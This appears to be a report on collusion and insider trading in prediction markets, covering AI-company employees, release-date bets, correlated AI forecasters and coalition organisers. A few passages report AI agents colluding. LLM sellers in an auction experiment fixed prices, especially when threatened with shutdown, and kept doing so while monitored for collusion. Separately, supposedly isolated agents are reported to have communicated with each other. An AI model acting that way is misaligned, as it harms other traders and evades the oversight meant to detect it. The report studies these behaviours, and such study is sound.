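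*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) proposes a way to run markets on outcomes that nobody can verify or collect on. Traders are paid according to how closely their reports match a reference trader's report, rather than the outcome. This can keep the incentive to misreport small if the reference trader has enough information that overlaps with what the others know. A Yes bet on extinction could then pay out while people are still alive. But a reference trader who belonged to a coalition could submit a report that rewarded the other members for a false forecast.

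## Traders who share an employer

Colleagues at an AI company can learn the same secret on the same day and discuss it in private. A shared employer is also the only link between traders with recorded cases in AI markets, though most of these cases are based on suspicious betting patterns rather than proof.

### The dismissal at OpenAI

In February 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on Polymarket and similar sites. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told staff about the dismissal in an internal message. OpenAI did not identify the employee or the trades. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes WIRED's report at length.

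Polymarket's trades appear on Polygon, a public blockchain, so anyone can see which wallet, or account address, made a bet, but not who owns the wallet. The financial data company Unusual Whales searched this record for bets on OpenAI going back to March 2023 and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades. Its criteria included the account's age, its trading history and the size of the bet. The flagged bets concerned the release dates of products such as GPT-5 and the video generator Sora, and whether Sam Altman would remain chief executive.

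In one cluster, 13 wallets that had never traded before bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in 2025. The average was about $24,000 per wallet.

### What a cluster of wallets can show

Matt Saincome, the chief executive of Unusual Whales, calls the clustering "the tell". It suggests a leak but doesn't show how many people were involved. One employee may have opened all 13 wallets to hide the size of a single bet. A group of colleagues or friends may have opened one each, with or without agreeing to share the winnings. Or an insider may have owned the first few, and strangers may have copied those bets after seeing them on the public ledger.

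The number of winning wallets is weaker evidence against luck than it looks. If the price was 50%, 13 strangers guessing independently would have a 1 in 8,192 chance of all being right, while one person who owned all 13 wallets would have a 1 in 2 chance. The number of clusters of new wallets that bet on the wrong date also matters, because an analyst who looks only at winners will find some that were merely lucky.

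Another flagged bet shows how hard it is to tell whether a trader had inside information. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return. The bet made over $16,000, and the wallet was never used to trade again. An insider might trade this way, but newspapers were already reporting talks about his return.

Investigators can sometimes narrow down who is behind a group of wallets. Wallets that received money from or sent winnings to the same address probably have one owner or belong to people who have an arrangement. People who are only copying another trader's bets place theirs later, usually at worse prices. But if each wallet gets its money through a large cryptocurrency exchange, the public ledger may not connect them, and investigators need the exchange's customer records or the employer's own files.

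### The charges against a Google engineer

The largest known case of alleged insider trading on prediction markets at a technology company involved a single account and bets unrelated to AI. On 27 May 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They allege that he bet on Google's annual list of the most-searched people after looking up confidential search data. According to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, a release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, he risked about $2.75 million between 15 October and 4 December 2025 through an account called AlphaRaccoon, and made about $1.2 million. The wire fraud and money laundering charges each carry up to 20 years in prison, and the commodities charge up to 10.

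Spagnuolo allegedly first backed the rapper Kendrick Lamar to top the list, then placed new bets after Google's figures showed the singer D4vd ahead (Fortune, 2026). If nearly all of the $2.75 million went into shares that paid out, he paid an average of about 70 cents a share. In that case, either other traders already thought the right answers were likely, or his own purchases had pushed the prices up.

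A magistrate released Spagnuolo on a $2.25 million bond, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Engineer Charged With Insider Trading on Polymarket* (2026). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, filed a parallel civil case. His lawyers told a judge at a July hearing that they were considering several defences, Law360 reported in *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case*. Law360 described him by then as a former Google engineer. The prosecutors' allegations remain unproven.

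In September 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) described a case at a different kind of employer, an accounting firm. An auditor's staff may learn secrets from many companies at once, so the members of a coalition need not work at the company they bet on.

### How quickly colleagues give away a secret

Insiders' trades can make a forecast more accurate because they move the price towards the truth. Markets open only to employees offer some evidence of this. In a 2015 study of internal markets at Google, Ford and a third company, Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz found that the markets' forecasts had a mean squared error up to 25% lower than the company experts' forecasts did.

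Employees also share mistakes. In an earlier study of Google's internal markets, Cowgill, Zitzewitz and Justin Wolfers found that prices were too optimistic about the company, and that people who sat within a few feet of each other tended to make similar trades. Staff at an AI company might likewise all overrate its next model, even if they had no inside information and hadn't agreed to trade together.

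When colleagues do know the truth, the price depends on whether they compete or cooperate. Take the earlier contract on a new AI model's benchmark score, which traders expect to be 50, and suppose four employees know that it will be 60. With the same amount of uninformed trading as before, Kyle's model gives these results:

| | Four rivals | A coalition of four |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts they buy in total | 200 | 100 |
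| Average price after they trade | $58 | $55 |
| Average profit per employee | $100 | $125 |

Each rival ignores how their purchases raise the price for the other three. A coalition takes this into account, so it buys less, earns more and leaves the price further from $60. The table assumes that the market makers know whether the four are cooperating. If they wrongly think the four are rivals, the coalition buys 125 contracts, the price still rises only to $55, and each member makes about $156. The same holds if one employee owns all four accounts.

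Such a coalition is fragile because a member can gain by secretly buying more than agreed. When the market makers know about the coalition, each member is supposed to buy 25 contracts. A member who secretly bought about 62 would make about $195, while each of the others would make only about $78. Colleagues who distrust one another may therefore prefer to give the money to one person who trades for everyone.

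Cooperation also affects how long private information stays out of the price. Kyle showed that a lone insider who can trade many times does so gradually, so the price reaches the true value only at the end of trading. Craig Holden and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in 1992 that if two or more insiders with the same information compete, each rushes to trade first, and nearly all their information enters the price almost immediately. Insiders in a coalition don't need to rush, so they can trade gradually, as a lone insider would. For a question about an approaching AI accident, this delay could do more harm than an error in the final price.

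A coalition can also mislead the market before trading on what it knows. In an LMSR with b at $100 and a price of 50%, colleagues who know that a release will happen make about $68 by moving the price straight to 99%. If they instead push it down to 30% and outsiders take it down to 20%, they can then raise it to 99% and make about $109 in total. But they lose $51 if a colleague outside the coalition corrects the price first, which is more likely when many people at the company know about the release.

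The known cases don't show that anyone delayed information on purpose. The bets on OpenAI's browser came in the last 40 hours, but the traders may have learned the launch date only then. Spagnuolo allegedly traded for seven weeks, during which the data he relied on kept changing. The OpenAI bets gave less than two days' warning, which would be little help to anyone planning a response to an AI system.

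### What fear of insiders does to other traders

Profits from inside information come from other traders or from the sponsor's subsidy. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom modelled the consequences in 1985, assuming that market makers set prices to break even.

Suppose a model's release by June looks 50% likely, and one order in ten comes from an insider who knows whether it will happen. The other traders buy and sell in equal numbers. Out of every 100 orders, 55 will be to buy if the release is going to happen (10 from insiders and 45 from others), but only 45 if it isn't. A market maker who receives an order to buy should therefore put the chance of a release at 55%, and must charge 55 cents for a Yes share. By the same reasoning, the market maker pays only 45 cents to someone who sells.

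If four orders in ten come from insiders, the buying price becomes 70 cents and the selling price 30 cents. An outside analyst whose research suggests a 60% chance would buy at 55 cents but not at 70, so the market price would not reflect that research. When outsiders leave, insiders make up a larger share of the remaining traders. In the first example, if half the outsiders left, the gap between the buying and selling prices would widen from 10 cents to about 18.

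Market makers respond to the number of insiders they suspect, so a false rumour can have the same effect as a real leak. In the experiment by Choo and colleagues, observers made poor use of accurate prices when they suspected manipulation. In a 2002 comparison of stock markets in 103 countries, Utpal Bhattacharya and Hazem Daouk found that the cost of raising money from shareholders did not change when a country passed a law against insider trading, but fell after the first prosecution. Investors seem to have demanded less compensation for the risk of trading against insiders once they saw a government enforce the law. A small market on AI incidents, where few outsiders trade, could be more sensitive to fear of insiders.

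### Employees who can decide the outcome

Chakraborty and Das (2014) point out in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* that traders sometimes have inside information about an outcome because they control it, as with software releases. They analyse a model in which two people trade and then vote on the result.

For instance, suppose an AI company has two new models, and Alice and Bob each decide whether to release one of them in June. A contract pays 50 cents for each model released, so it will be worth nothing, 50 cents or $1. Each has private evidence about whether a release is wise. The market is an LMSR with b set to $100, and it opens at 50%. Alice trades first. Bob may then trade or stay away, and if he stays away, he decides whether to release his model on his own evidence alone.

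Once Alice has raised the price above 50%, she gains from every release, so she will release her own model whatever her evidence suggests. If Bob sees that she has moved the price to p, he has two options:

- He can release his model as well, which makes the contract worth $1, and push the price to 100%. This earns him 100 ln(1/p).
- He can hold his model back, which makes the contract worth 50 cents, and return the price to 50%. This earns him 50 ln(0.5/p) + 50 ln(0.5/(1 − p)).

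The two amounts are equal when (1 − p)/p is one quarter, which means a price of 80%. With amounts rounded to the nearest dollar, Bob's choice looks like this:

| Price after Alice's trade | Bob's profit if he releases | Bob's profit if he holds back | Alice's resulting profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $36 | $9 | $34 |
| 80% | $22 | $22 | $47 |
| 90% | $11 | $51 | −$51 |

Moving the price to 70% would leave Bob more profit than necessary, while moving it to 90% would leave him so little that he would do better by holding back his model and making Alice's bet lose. In the collusive equilibrium, Alice therefore moves the price to 80%, both release their models, and together they collect $69, the most the sponsor can lose. If Alice thinks Bob's evidence is more likely to be against a release, she moves the price to 20% instead and both hold back their models. Under the quadratic rule, the two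 thresholds are 75% and 25%.

Alice and Bob can coordinate without speaking because Bob can tell from the price what Alice will do. An investigator who searched their messages might therefore find no evidence of coordination.

Alice colludes unless Bob is very unlikely to trade, in which case she sets the price at her honest estimate of the outcome. In an example with the quadratic rule, where Alice sees a 75% chance that Bob's evidence favours a release, Chakraborty and Das calculate that she colludes unless the chance that he won't trade exceeds about 95%.

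When Alice and Bob collude, the price after Bob's trade still matches the outcome exactly, and both traders look like excellent forecasters. But collusion makes the decision worse, because neither of them used the evidence to decide whether to release a model. The price before Bob's trade is also uninformative, since it is 80% whether Alice's reasons for expecting a release are strong or weak.

If the two agree to share their winnings, the thresholds disappear. The $51 that Bob can make by holding back at 90% comes entirely from Alice, so the pair gain nothing from it. Alice can then push the price almost to 100% immediately.

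The model leaves out everything the two traders might gain or lose outside the market, such as their jobs. In practice, a market is dangerous only if changing the outcome costs little compared with the possible winnings.

Many people usually have to approve a release, but one engineer may be able to delay it by reporting a fault the day before the deadline. The temptation to do this is greatest when everyone expects the release to go ahead. At a Yes price of 95 cents, a No share costs about 5 cents, so $5,000 buys shares that pay $100,000 if the release slips past the deadline, provided other traders will sell that many.

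A pause in training is different because only a few executives can order one, and it would cost their company far more than they could win from Kalshi's small contract on pauses. But that contract doesn't define a pause, so an executive could affect the outcome just by choosing how to describe an ordinary delay.

Contracts on AI incidents often depend on what becomes public. Employees who know about an unreported incident can buy No and stay silent until the deadline, or buy Yes and tell a journalist. The second option rewards people for revealing a danger, which may be good for the public, but the contract would also reward someone for causing an incident.

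### The rules on inside information

US prosecutors treat trading on an employer's secrets as fraud against the employer. In the Google case, they and the CFTC both rely on section 6(c)(1) of the Commodity Exchange Act, which bans deceptive or manipulative devices in connection with swaps, a class of derivatives. Carlton Fields' *DOJ and CFTC Run New Routes to Pursue Insider Trading Case* explains that Spagnuolo's alleged offence was breaching his duty of trust and confidentiality to Google. The law firm Debevoise's *Polymarket Insider Trading Charges Illustrate DOJ and CFTC Prediction Markets Enforcement Strategy* (2026) concludes that the same theory could apply to anyone who misappropriates confidential information to bet on events.

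The theory depends on a breach of duty, but US derivatives law has traditionally let businesses trade on what they lawfully know about their own plans, as a grain company does when it hedges a harvest. An AI company that bet on its own release dates, or allowed its staff to, might not be deceiving anyone it owed a duty to. The most powerful kind of coalition, one organised by the employer, could therefore be the hardest to prosecute under this theory.

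Whether event contracts are swaps at all is also unsettled. Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* cites a March 2026 federal ruling in Michigan that the contracts in a case about Polymarket were not swaps. The same question has come up in the case of Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a special forces soldier accused of using classified information to bet on the US operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Van Dyke asked the court to dismiss the charges, and in August 2026 prosecutors urged the judge to refuse, as ABC News reported in *Soldier charged over Polymarket trades seeks dismissal* (2026). In early December, Tupikova's *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (2026) reported that his trial was about to begin with the question still open.

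Traders outside the US are also harder to prosecute. Spagnuolo lives in Switzerland and allegedly traded on Polymarket's international site, which does not admit US traders. Goldstein, Murphy and Benjamin (2026), in *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*, explain that the law covers foreign trades only if they have a direct and significant connection with US commerce. They think the government's best argument may be that the trades harmed Google, a US company. Many employees of Chinese and European AI developers would be even harder to prosecute, because they live outside the US and would be trading on a foreign company's secrets.

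The exchange Kalshi says it bans insider trading, and it has punished people who broke the ban. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Kalshi fined a video editor $20,000 and suspended him for two years after he traded about $4,000 on markets about his employer, the YouTube creator MrBeast. Registered US exchanges must also avoid listing contracts that are readily susceptible to manipulation. This requirement is relevant to contracts on outcomes that one employee can change.

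Polymarket used to be more welcoming to insiders. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* quotes its chief executive, Shayne Coplan, praising the site in 2025 for creating a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market". By June 2026, prediction markets were racing to curb insider trading, according to ABC News's *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). Polymarket's pseudonymous accounts still make it difficult to block particular employees before they trade.

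AI companies can enforce their rules more directly, by dismissing employees. OpenAI prohibits employees from using its confidential information for personal gain, explicitly including on prediction markets. Google had required Spagnuolo to certify that he understood its confidentiality and ethics policies, but this did not prevent the alleged trades.

### Whether bans exclude the people who know most

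Coplan's argument is stronger for AI risk than for celebrity searches. The people who run an AI company's safety tests may know about a danger months before anyone else, and the public would benefit from a price that reflected it. A ban keeps out only the employees who obey it, so the market relies on the least scrupulous insiders for that information.

Defenders of the bans can answer that most leaks so far have concerned product launches, and the public gains little from learning of a launch a day or two early. Letting staff bet on safety tests would also give a company a reason to show the results to fewer people, and some of the people excluded might have noticed a problem. Anyone who can influence the outcome they bet on may also do harm that outweighs any gain in accuracy.

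The effect of a ban depends on how broad it is. A rule against using confidential information still lets an AI researcher bet on the risk of a catastrophe by 2050, since such a forecast rests mainly on general expertise. Kalshi goes further in its pause contract by excluding all employees of the four companies involved, which keeps out their opinions as well as their confidential information. This broader ban is easier to enforce, because the exchange needs to know only where a trader works, and it makes sense for a question whose outcome a few of those employees could decide.

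Employees can also contribute forecasts without profiting at the expense of outsiders. LEAP already surveys some of them, and an AI company could run an internal market and share its prices with a regulator. But an employer that controls the market can see who bets on an accident, and employees who fear for their jobs may keep their real estimates to themselves.

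## Traders who share an AI model

Ten strangers who each let the same AI model trade for them may buy and sell together, as a coalition would. But they have much less to gain from a scoring rule, because the surplus comes from disagreement among traders, and copies of one model mostly agree.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen et al., 2026) explains why averaging the forecasts of several AI models helps. The squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Under the quadratic rule, that variance is also a coalition's surplus per member. The amount per member that a coalition can take from the sponsor therefore equals the reduction in squared error that the sponsor could have gained by averaging honest reports. If ten forecasters all say about 30%, the coalition can take almost nothing, and the last nine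 forecasts add very little to the sponsor's accuracy.

Sharing a model can do harm even if everybody reports honestly. If ten traders submit the same model's forecasts, a sponsor who pays each of them separately is paying ten times for one opinion. Onlookers may mistake the matching forecasts for a consensus, and a ranking can't separate the traders because their accounts all give the same answers.

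### How many forecasters ten copies are worth

The error correlation, written ρ, measures how far forecasters are wrong on the same questions. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Suppose N forecasters have errors that average zero, with a mean square of v, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ. The average of their forecasts then has a mean squared error of

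v × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

With independent errors this would be v/N. The group is therefore worth as much as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters, which is its effective number. Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.70 are worth 10/7.3, or about 1.4. A thousand are worth 1,000/700.3, which is also about 1.4, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ.

The surplus per member under the quadratic rule is v minus the squared error of the average, so it shrinks in proportion to 1 − ρ:

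| Error correlation | Effective number of 10 forecasters | Effective number of 1,000 | Surplus, compared with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 0.20 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 80% |
| 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 60% |
| 0.70 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 30% |

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.70 among copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. Ten copies traded in an LMSR with b set to 100, on 50 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. Each copy started with $100 and kept its winnings for later questions. The copies took turns in random order for three rounds per question. Each copy named an answer and its confidence, and bought shares only if its confidence was above the price.

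Markets with 5, 20 and 40 agents favoured the right answer 66% to 70% of the time, about as often as one agent alone. The effective number of agents stayed between 1.4 and 1.5.

Mixing models helped more than adding copies. Across four families of small models, pairs of agents from the same family had an average correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. Pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten forecasters equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Begin and colleagues also lowered the correlation among ten copies of one model from 0.60 to 0.44 by giving them different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert.

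### Before and after preference training

Developers usually train a model on text, then on examples of good answers, and then on preferences between pairs of answers. This last step makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Begin and colleagues compared three models just before and just after it:

| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
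| Princeton's version of Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |

Their explanation is that preference training concentrates a model's output on one favoured answer, so separate copies give the same answer more often. The first row probably overstates the effect, because the Princeton model barely beat guessing before this training, and random guesses are uncorrelated.

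The larger Tulu model also became much more accurate, so a higher correlation is not always a bad sign. The effective number can also rise while accuracy falls. When Begin and colleagues raised Llama's temperature, a setting that makes its output more random, from 0.3 to 1.5, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.21 and the effective number rose from 1.2 to 3.4. The copies disagreed more because each made more random mistakes, and accuracy fell from 71% to 62%.

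### What the experiment leaves open

Begin and colleagues also conclude that the ten-agent market was less accurate than a single agent, but their numbers don't establish this. It is safer to conclude that the extra agents didn't measurably improve accuracy. The market was right 67.6% of the time, give or take 5.2 points, and the single agent 70.2%. They report the same 67.6% for nine honest agents and one adversary, while two other runs with ten honest agents scored 68.0% and 70.4%.

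The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Models trained on similar text pick up the same myths, so this test may produce unusually high correlations. The answers were fixed, so no news arrived during trading. The agents were 90% to 100% confident whether or not they were right, and they followed a fixed betting rule instead of trying to maximise profit. A trader on Polymarket would probably use a larger, newer model that can search the web.

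The formula comes from survey sampling. It describes a simple average, whereas a market gives more weight to traders who bet more. Begin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived the formula from how prices move in an LMSR.

### Forecasts of real events

Larger comparisons also find that models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, two models that both erred chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even from different companies, which suggests that shared mistakes could become more common as models improve.

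However, the 33% baseline assumes that models are equally likely to pick each wrong option. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim that models agree too much depends on such a baseline. Two unrelated models will look correlated if both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved forecasting questions from Metaculus. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference. Spiro contrasts this correlation with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research.

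Part of the 0.77 arises because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Suppose two people forecast a series of coin tosses, each reporting 50% plus or minus a random amount of about 10 points. Their reports are unrelated, but both errors include the same outcome, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.01), or 0.96. Errors on hard questions can therefore be highly correlated simply because nobody could have known the answer.

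*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) reports an even higher figure for the stock market. It covers daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks between February and November 2026. When all three models made a call on the same stock, all three calls were Buy at least 95% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, making the three equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. But Zhang did not count a Hold as a call, so the sample excludes days when one model rated a stock Buy and another rated it Hold.

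Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, used newer models and questions from Polymarket. They correlated the squared errors of each pair of models on 1,152 questions that resolved after June 2025, which measures how much the two models did badly on the same questions. The correlation averaged 0.75 among four Claude models from versions 4.1 to 4.6, and 0.53 between those and two older Qwen models. These figures can't be used directly in the effective-number formula, which needs the correlation of the errors themselves.

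Another way to measure redundancy is to test whether adding a model improves the combined forecast. Aitchison and colleagues tried every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one, on 113 questions from a Metaculus bot tournament. The best combination used two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points on Metaculus' scale, where a perfect forecast earns 100. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other.

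*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that in 11 of 16 comparisons, some pair of weaker models did at least as well as the strongest single model. With about 70 pairs in each comparison, a few may have done well by luck. Adding more models to a pair did not consistently help. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026), a program that learned to weight 15 models gave larger weights to models whose errors were unusual, and accuracy had little effect on the weights.

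A second or third model from another developer can add information that another copy of the same model doesn't. But when a sponsor pays each forecaster by a scoring rule, the disagreement that makes mixed models useful also lets their owners collect a surplus by coordinating their reports.

AI traders can also improve a mostly human market, even if they count as only one forecaster. In *TimeSeek* (2026), the errors of ten models correlated only 0.19 to 0.41 with the market's errors. On one set of market questions in *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a mixture of about one-third AI forecast and two-thirds market price was more accurate than either alone. But the AI forecasts should not dominate, because Douven found that on Manifold questions the average of 15 models had about twice the squared error of the market price on a comparable date.

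### Agents that hold different evidence

Copies of one model can know different things if their owners give them different documents. They can also learn from the price, but they may count the same evidence more than once if they don't recognise each other's trades. Suppose ten copies read the same memo, and each concludes that the odds of an event are 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If each also treats every earlier copy's trade as independent evidence, the tenth will put the odds at 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%, even though the memo still supports only 67%.

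Galanis tested how well AI agents reason from prices when each knows something different. In each of the first wave's 1,772 markets, three agents traded on whether a company's profits would exceed a target. The answer depended on three yes-or-no facts, such as whether sales in one country had passed 1 million, and the three agents together always knew all of them. Eight of the twelve teams were three copies of one model, and the other four mixed models.

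In the two easiest settings, the median market ended near 100% on the right answer. That probability fell to 73% in the third setting and to 50%, no better than chance, in the hardest. All the contracts were separable, so Ostrovsky's theorem implies that fully rational traders would have found the answer every time.

In the hardest setting, the contract pays if exactly two of the three facts are Yes, and each trader knows the two facts that the other traders' names stand for but not their own. All three are in fact Yes, so the contract is worth nothing. If the price opens at 50%, rational traders would work this out as follows:

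- The first trader sees two Yes facts, can't tell whether the third is also Yes, and leaves the price at 50%. This tells the others that the first trader did not see two No facts.
- The second trader also sees two Yes facts and leaves the price at 50%.
- The third trader considers what would have happened if the fact hidden from them were No. The second trader would then have seen one Yes and one No, worked out from the first trader's inaction that the remaining fact was Yes, and raised the price to 100%. Since that did not happen, the hidden fact must be Yes, and the third trader sells until the price is close to zero.

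People also struggle with puzzles of this kind. In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the three easier settings but not in the hardest, where their markets more often ended near 50% instead of strongly favoring the wrong answer.

Some of the agents could post public messages. Three honest messages would have settled any of these markets, but allowing messages did not make prices significantly more accurate. In 99% of markets, the agents' public comments were on average shorter than their private reasoning. Sharing a model and being able to post messages was therefore not enough to make the agents pool their information. However, Galanis had told each agent to maximise its own profit, and agents that split their winnings would have had a reason to share what they knew.

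Teams with more capable models made smaller errors on average, mainly because they avoided the few markets that settled on the wrong answer with near certainty. Mixing models may help when agents discuss a question. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which discussion improved the accuracy of mixed groups but not of groups that used a single model.

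### Programs that learn to cooperate

Trading programs can also learn to behave like a coalition without any agreement. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which several informed traders were programs that learned by trial and error. As Galanis notes, the programs colluded, which weakened competition and made the market less efficient. In some simulations, the programs responded to an unusual price by trading aggressively for a while, which punished any program that had placed a larger order than the rest. In others, all the programs learned to avoid large orders after random early losses. In both cases, they traded less than competing traders would, so the price reflected less of their information, as with the coalition of four employees in Kyle's model.

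These programs learned over very many rounds in the same market. A question such as whether an AI company will pause training comes up once, so a program has little chance to learn such a strategy. The danger is greater in market making, where a program sets prices all day, and perhaps in the monthly markets on the best AI model. The language models in Galanis's experiment showed little ability to plan across rounds, and their markets did not become more accurate when Galanis told the models what had happened in earlier ones.

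Language models may not need practice to cooperate, however, because their training data includes text about cartels. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five AI sellers and five AI buyers traded for 30 rounds. A unit was worth $80 to every seller and $100 to every buyer, so the competitive price was $90. When the sellers could message each other, they asked for more than $90 throughout, and their asking prices grew more alike. Without messages, their asking prices did not stay above $90 after the first ten rounds.

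Sellers did not clearly benefit from cooperating. Trades averaged $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, a difference within the margin of error, and the sellers who could talk made less profit because they sold less. Groups that mixed GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers were not consistently less collusive than groups that used one model. The largest effect came from a message in which management threatened to shut down agents that failed to keep their profit margins healthy. The average price then rose to $96.26 and stayed there even when the sellers knew that another agent was checking their messages for collusion.

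Sellers in the auction all want a high price, but most traders in a prediction market don't care whether the price is high or low, as long as they buy below the true value or sell above it. The auction is therefore most like a prediction market in which the agents' owners have outside reasons to push the price in the same direction. If an AI company told its trading agents to keep the price of an accident contract low, the agents might cooperate without being explicitly asked to.

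Advanced models may also act alike when doing so makes them lose. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) describes a game in which eleven agents repeatedly choose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. The most advanced models' choices correlated at 0.22 to 0.25, while weaker models' choices were almost uncorrelated. When all eleven agents used advanced models, each lost an average of 0.40 points a round, compared with 0.26 when all used weaker ones.

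An exchange or sponsor also can't assume that agents are separate just because someone set them up that way. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR found that supposedly isolated AI agents in a cybersecurity test had communicated with each other.

### AI agents' share of trading

Begin and colleagues note that Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold all support algorithmic traders, but there seems to be no public estimate of how much of their trading comes from AI agents. Even the exchanges may not know, because an automated account may run a simple program without a language model, and someone who enters orders by hand may be copying a chatbot. Metaculus' bot tournaments are an exception, since every competitor there is a bot.

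As with the whale in the earlier simulation, the lasting error in the price is the agents' share of the money times the error they have in common. The three models in Spiro's study overestimated the chance of Yes by 7 to 14 points, with an average of 11. If agents with that average bias held 30% of the money and everyone else was right on average, the price would be about 3 points too high. If they held 3%, it would be a third of a point too high.

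People who consult a model and then trade for themselves could spread the same bias. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the following months, the community's forecasts moved towards the models' later answers, but no more than a general movement towards the truth would explain. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it covered a period when few forecasters could have relied on AI.

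### When the question is about AI

None of these studies measures error correlation on questions about AI. The closest are the science and technology questions that Li and colleagues took from Polymarket. The four Claude models had mean squared errors of 0.159 to 0.190 on these, about the same as on all topics. However, there were fewer than a hundred of these questions, and not all were about AI.

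The correlation may well be higher on questions about AI. Li and colleagues found that models' errors were more alike on events after their training data ended. Among the Claude models, the correlation rose from 0.53 on earlier events to 0.75 on later ones. AI changes so quickly that a model's training data soon go out of date. Models trained at about the same time could all underestimate what newer systems can do. Web search would correct this only if the models found the latest results and gave them enough weight.

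Models may also be too lenient when they assess similar models. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers and found that they tended to overrate less accurate models, especially ones from the same company as the marker, because a marker accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. An agent that bets on which company has the best model, or on whether a new system is safe, could share the blind spots of the system it is assessing. The company that supplies the model could also use a single update to change the forecasts of every account that uses it, which would give the company some of the power of a go-between.

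Begin and colleagues suggest that platforms monitor the effective number of forecasters and consider asking traders to disclose which model they use. A tournament such as Metaculus' could monitor that number using its resolved questions, but this would be harder on Polymarket because accounts are pseudonymous. For a catastrophe by 2100, nobody can calculate the correlation between forecasters' errors until the outcome is known. If fifty agents all put the risk at 2%, a sponsor can't tell from their forecasts whether they reached that estimate independently.

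## Who profits from organising the traders

A coalition needs an organiser to collect its members' forecasts, work out the common report and divide the money. Chun and Shachter point out that the organiser can keep the whole surplus. Their example is a web portal that offers to enter people's forecasts for them, and its customers need not know they have joined a coalition.

### The portal's contract

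Suppose a sponsor pays $1,000 for a perfect quadratic score, and the three forecasters who believe 40%, 50% and 90% all use the same portal. The portal promises each of them whatever their own report would have earned, and then reports 60% for all three:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor pays the portal | $2,520 | $1,920 |
| Portal pays the forecaster who said 40% | $640 | $840 |
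| Portal pays the forecaster who said 50% | $750 | $750 |
| Portal pays the forecaster who said 90% | $990 | $190 |
| Portal keeps | $140 | $140 |

The $140 is the 0.14 surplus from the earlier example. The portal earns it in both outcomes, so it needs no knowledge of the event. It still faces ordinary business risks, such as a sponsor discovering the arrangement and refusing to pay.

Customers do best by reporting their true beliefs to the portal, because a strictly proper scoring rule sets each customer's payment using only their own report. Unlike members who split the surplus, customers can't gain by exaggerating to make the group look more divided.

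The sponsor receives three reports of 60%, while the portal holds the individual forecasts of 40%, 50% and 90%. Once enough questions have resolved, the portal's operator can also tell which customers forecast well. The operator could sell this information to the sponsor, who meant to buy it in the first place, or use it to bet in other markets.

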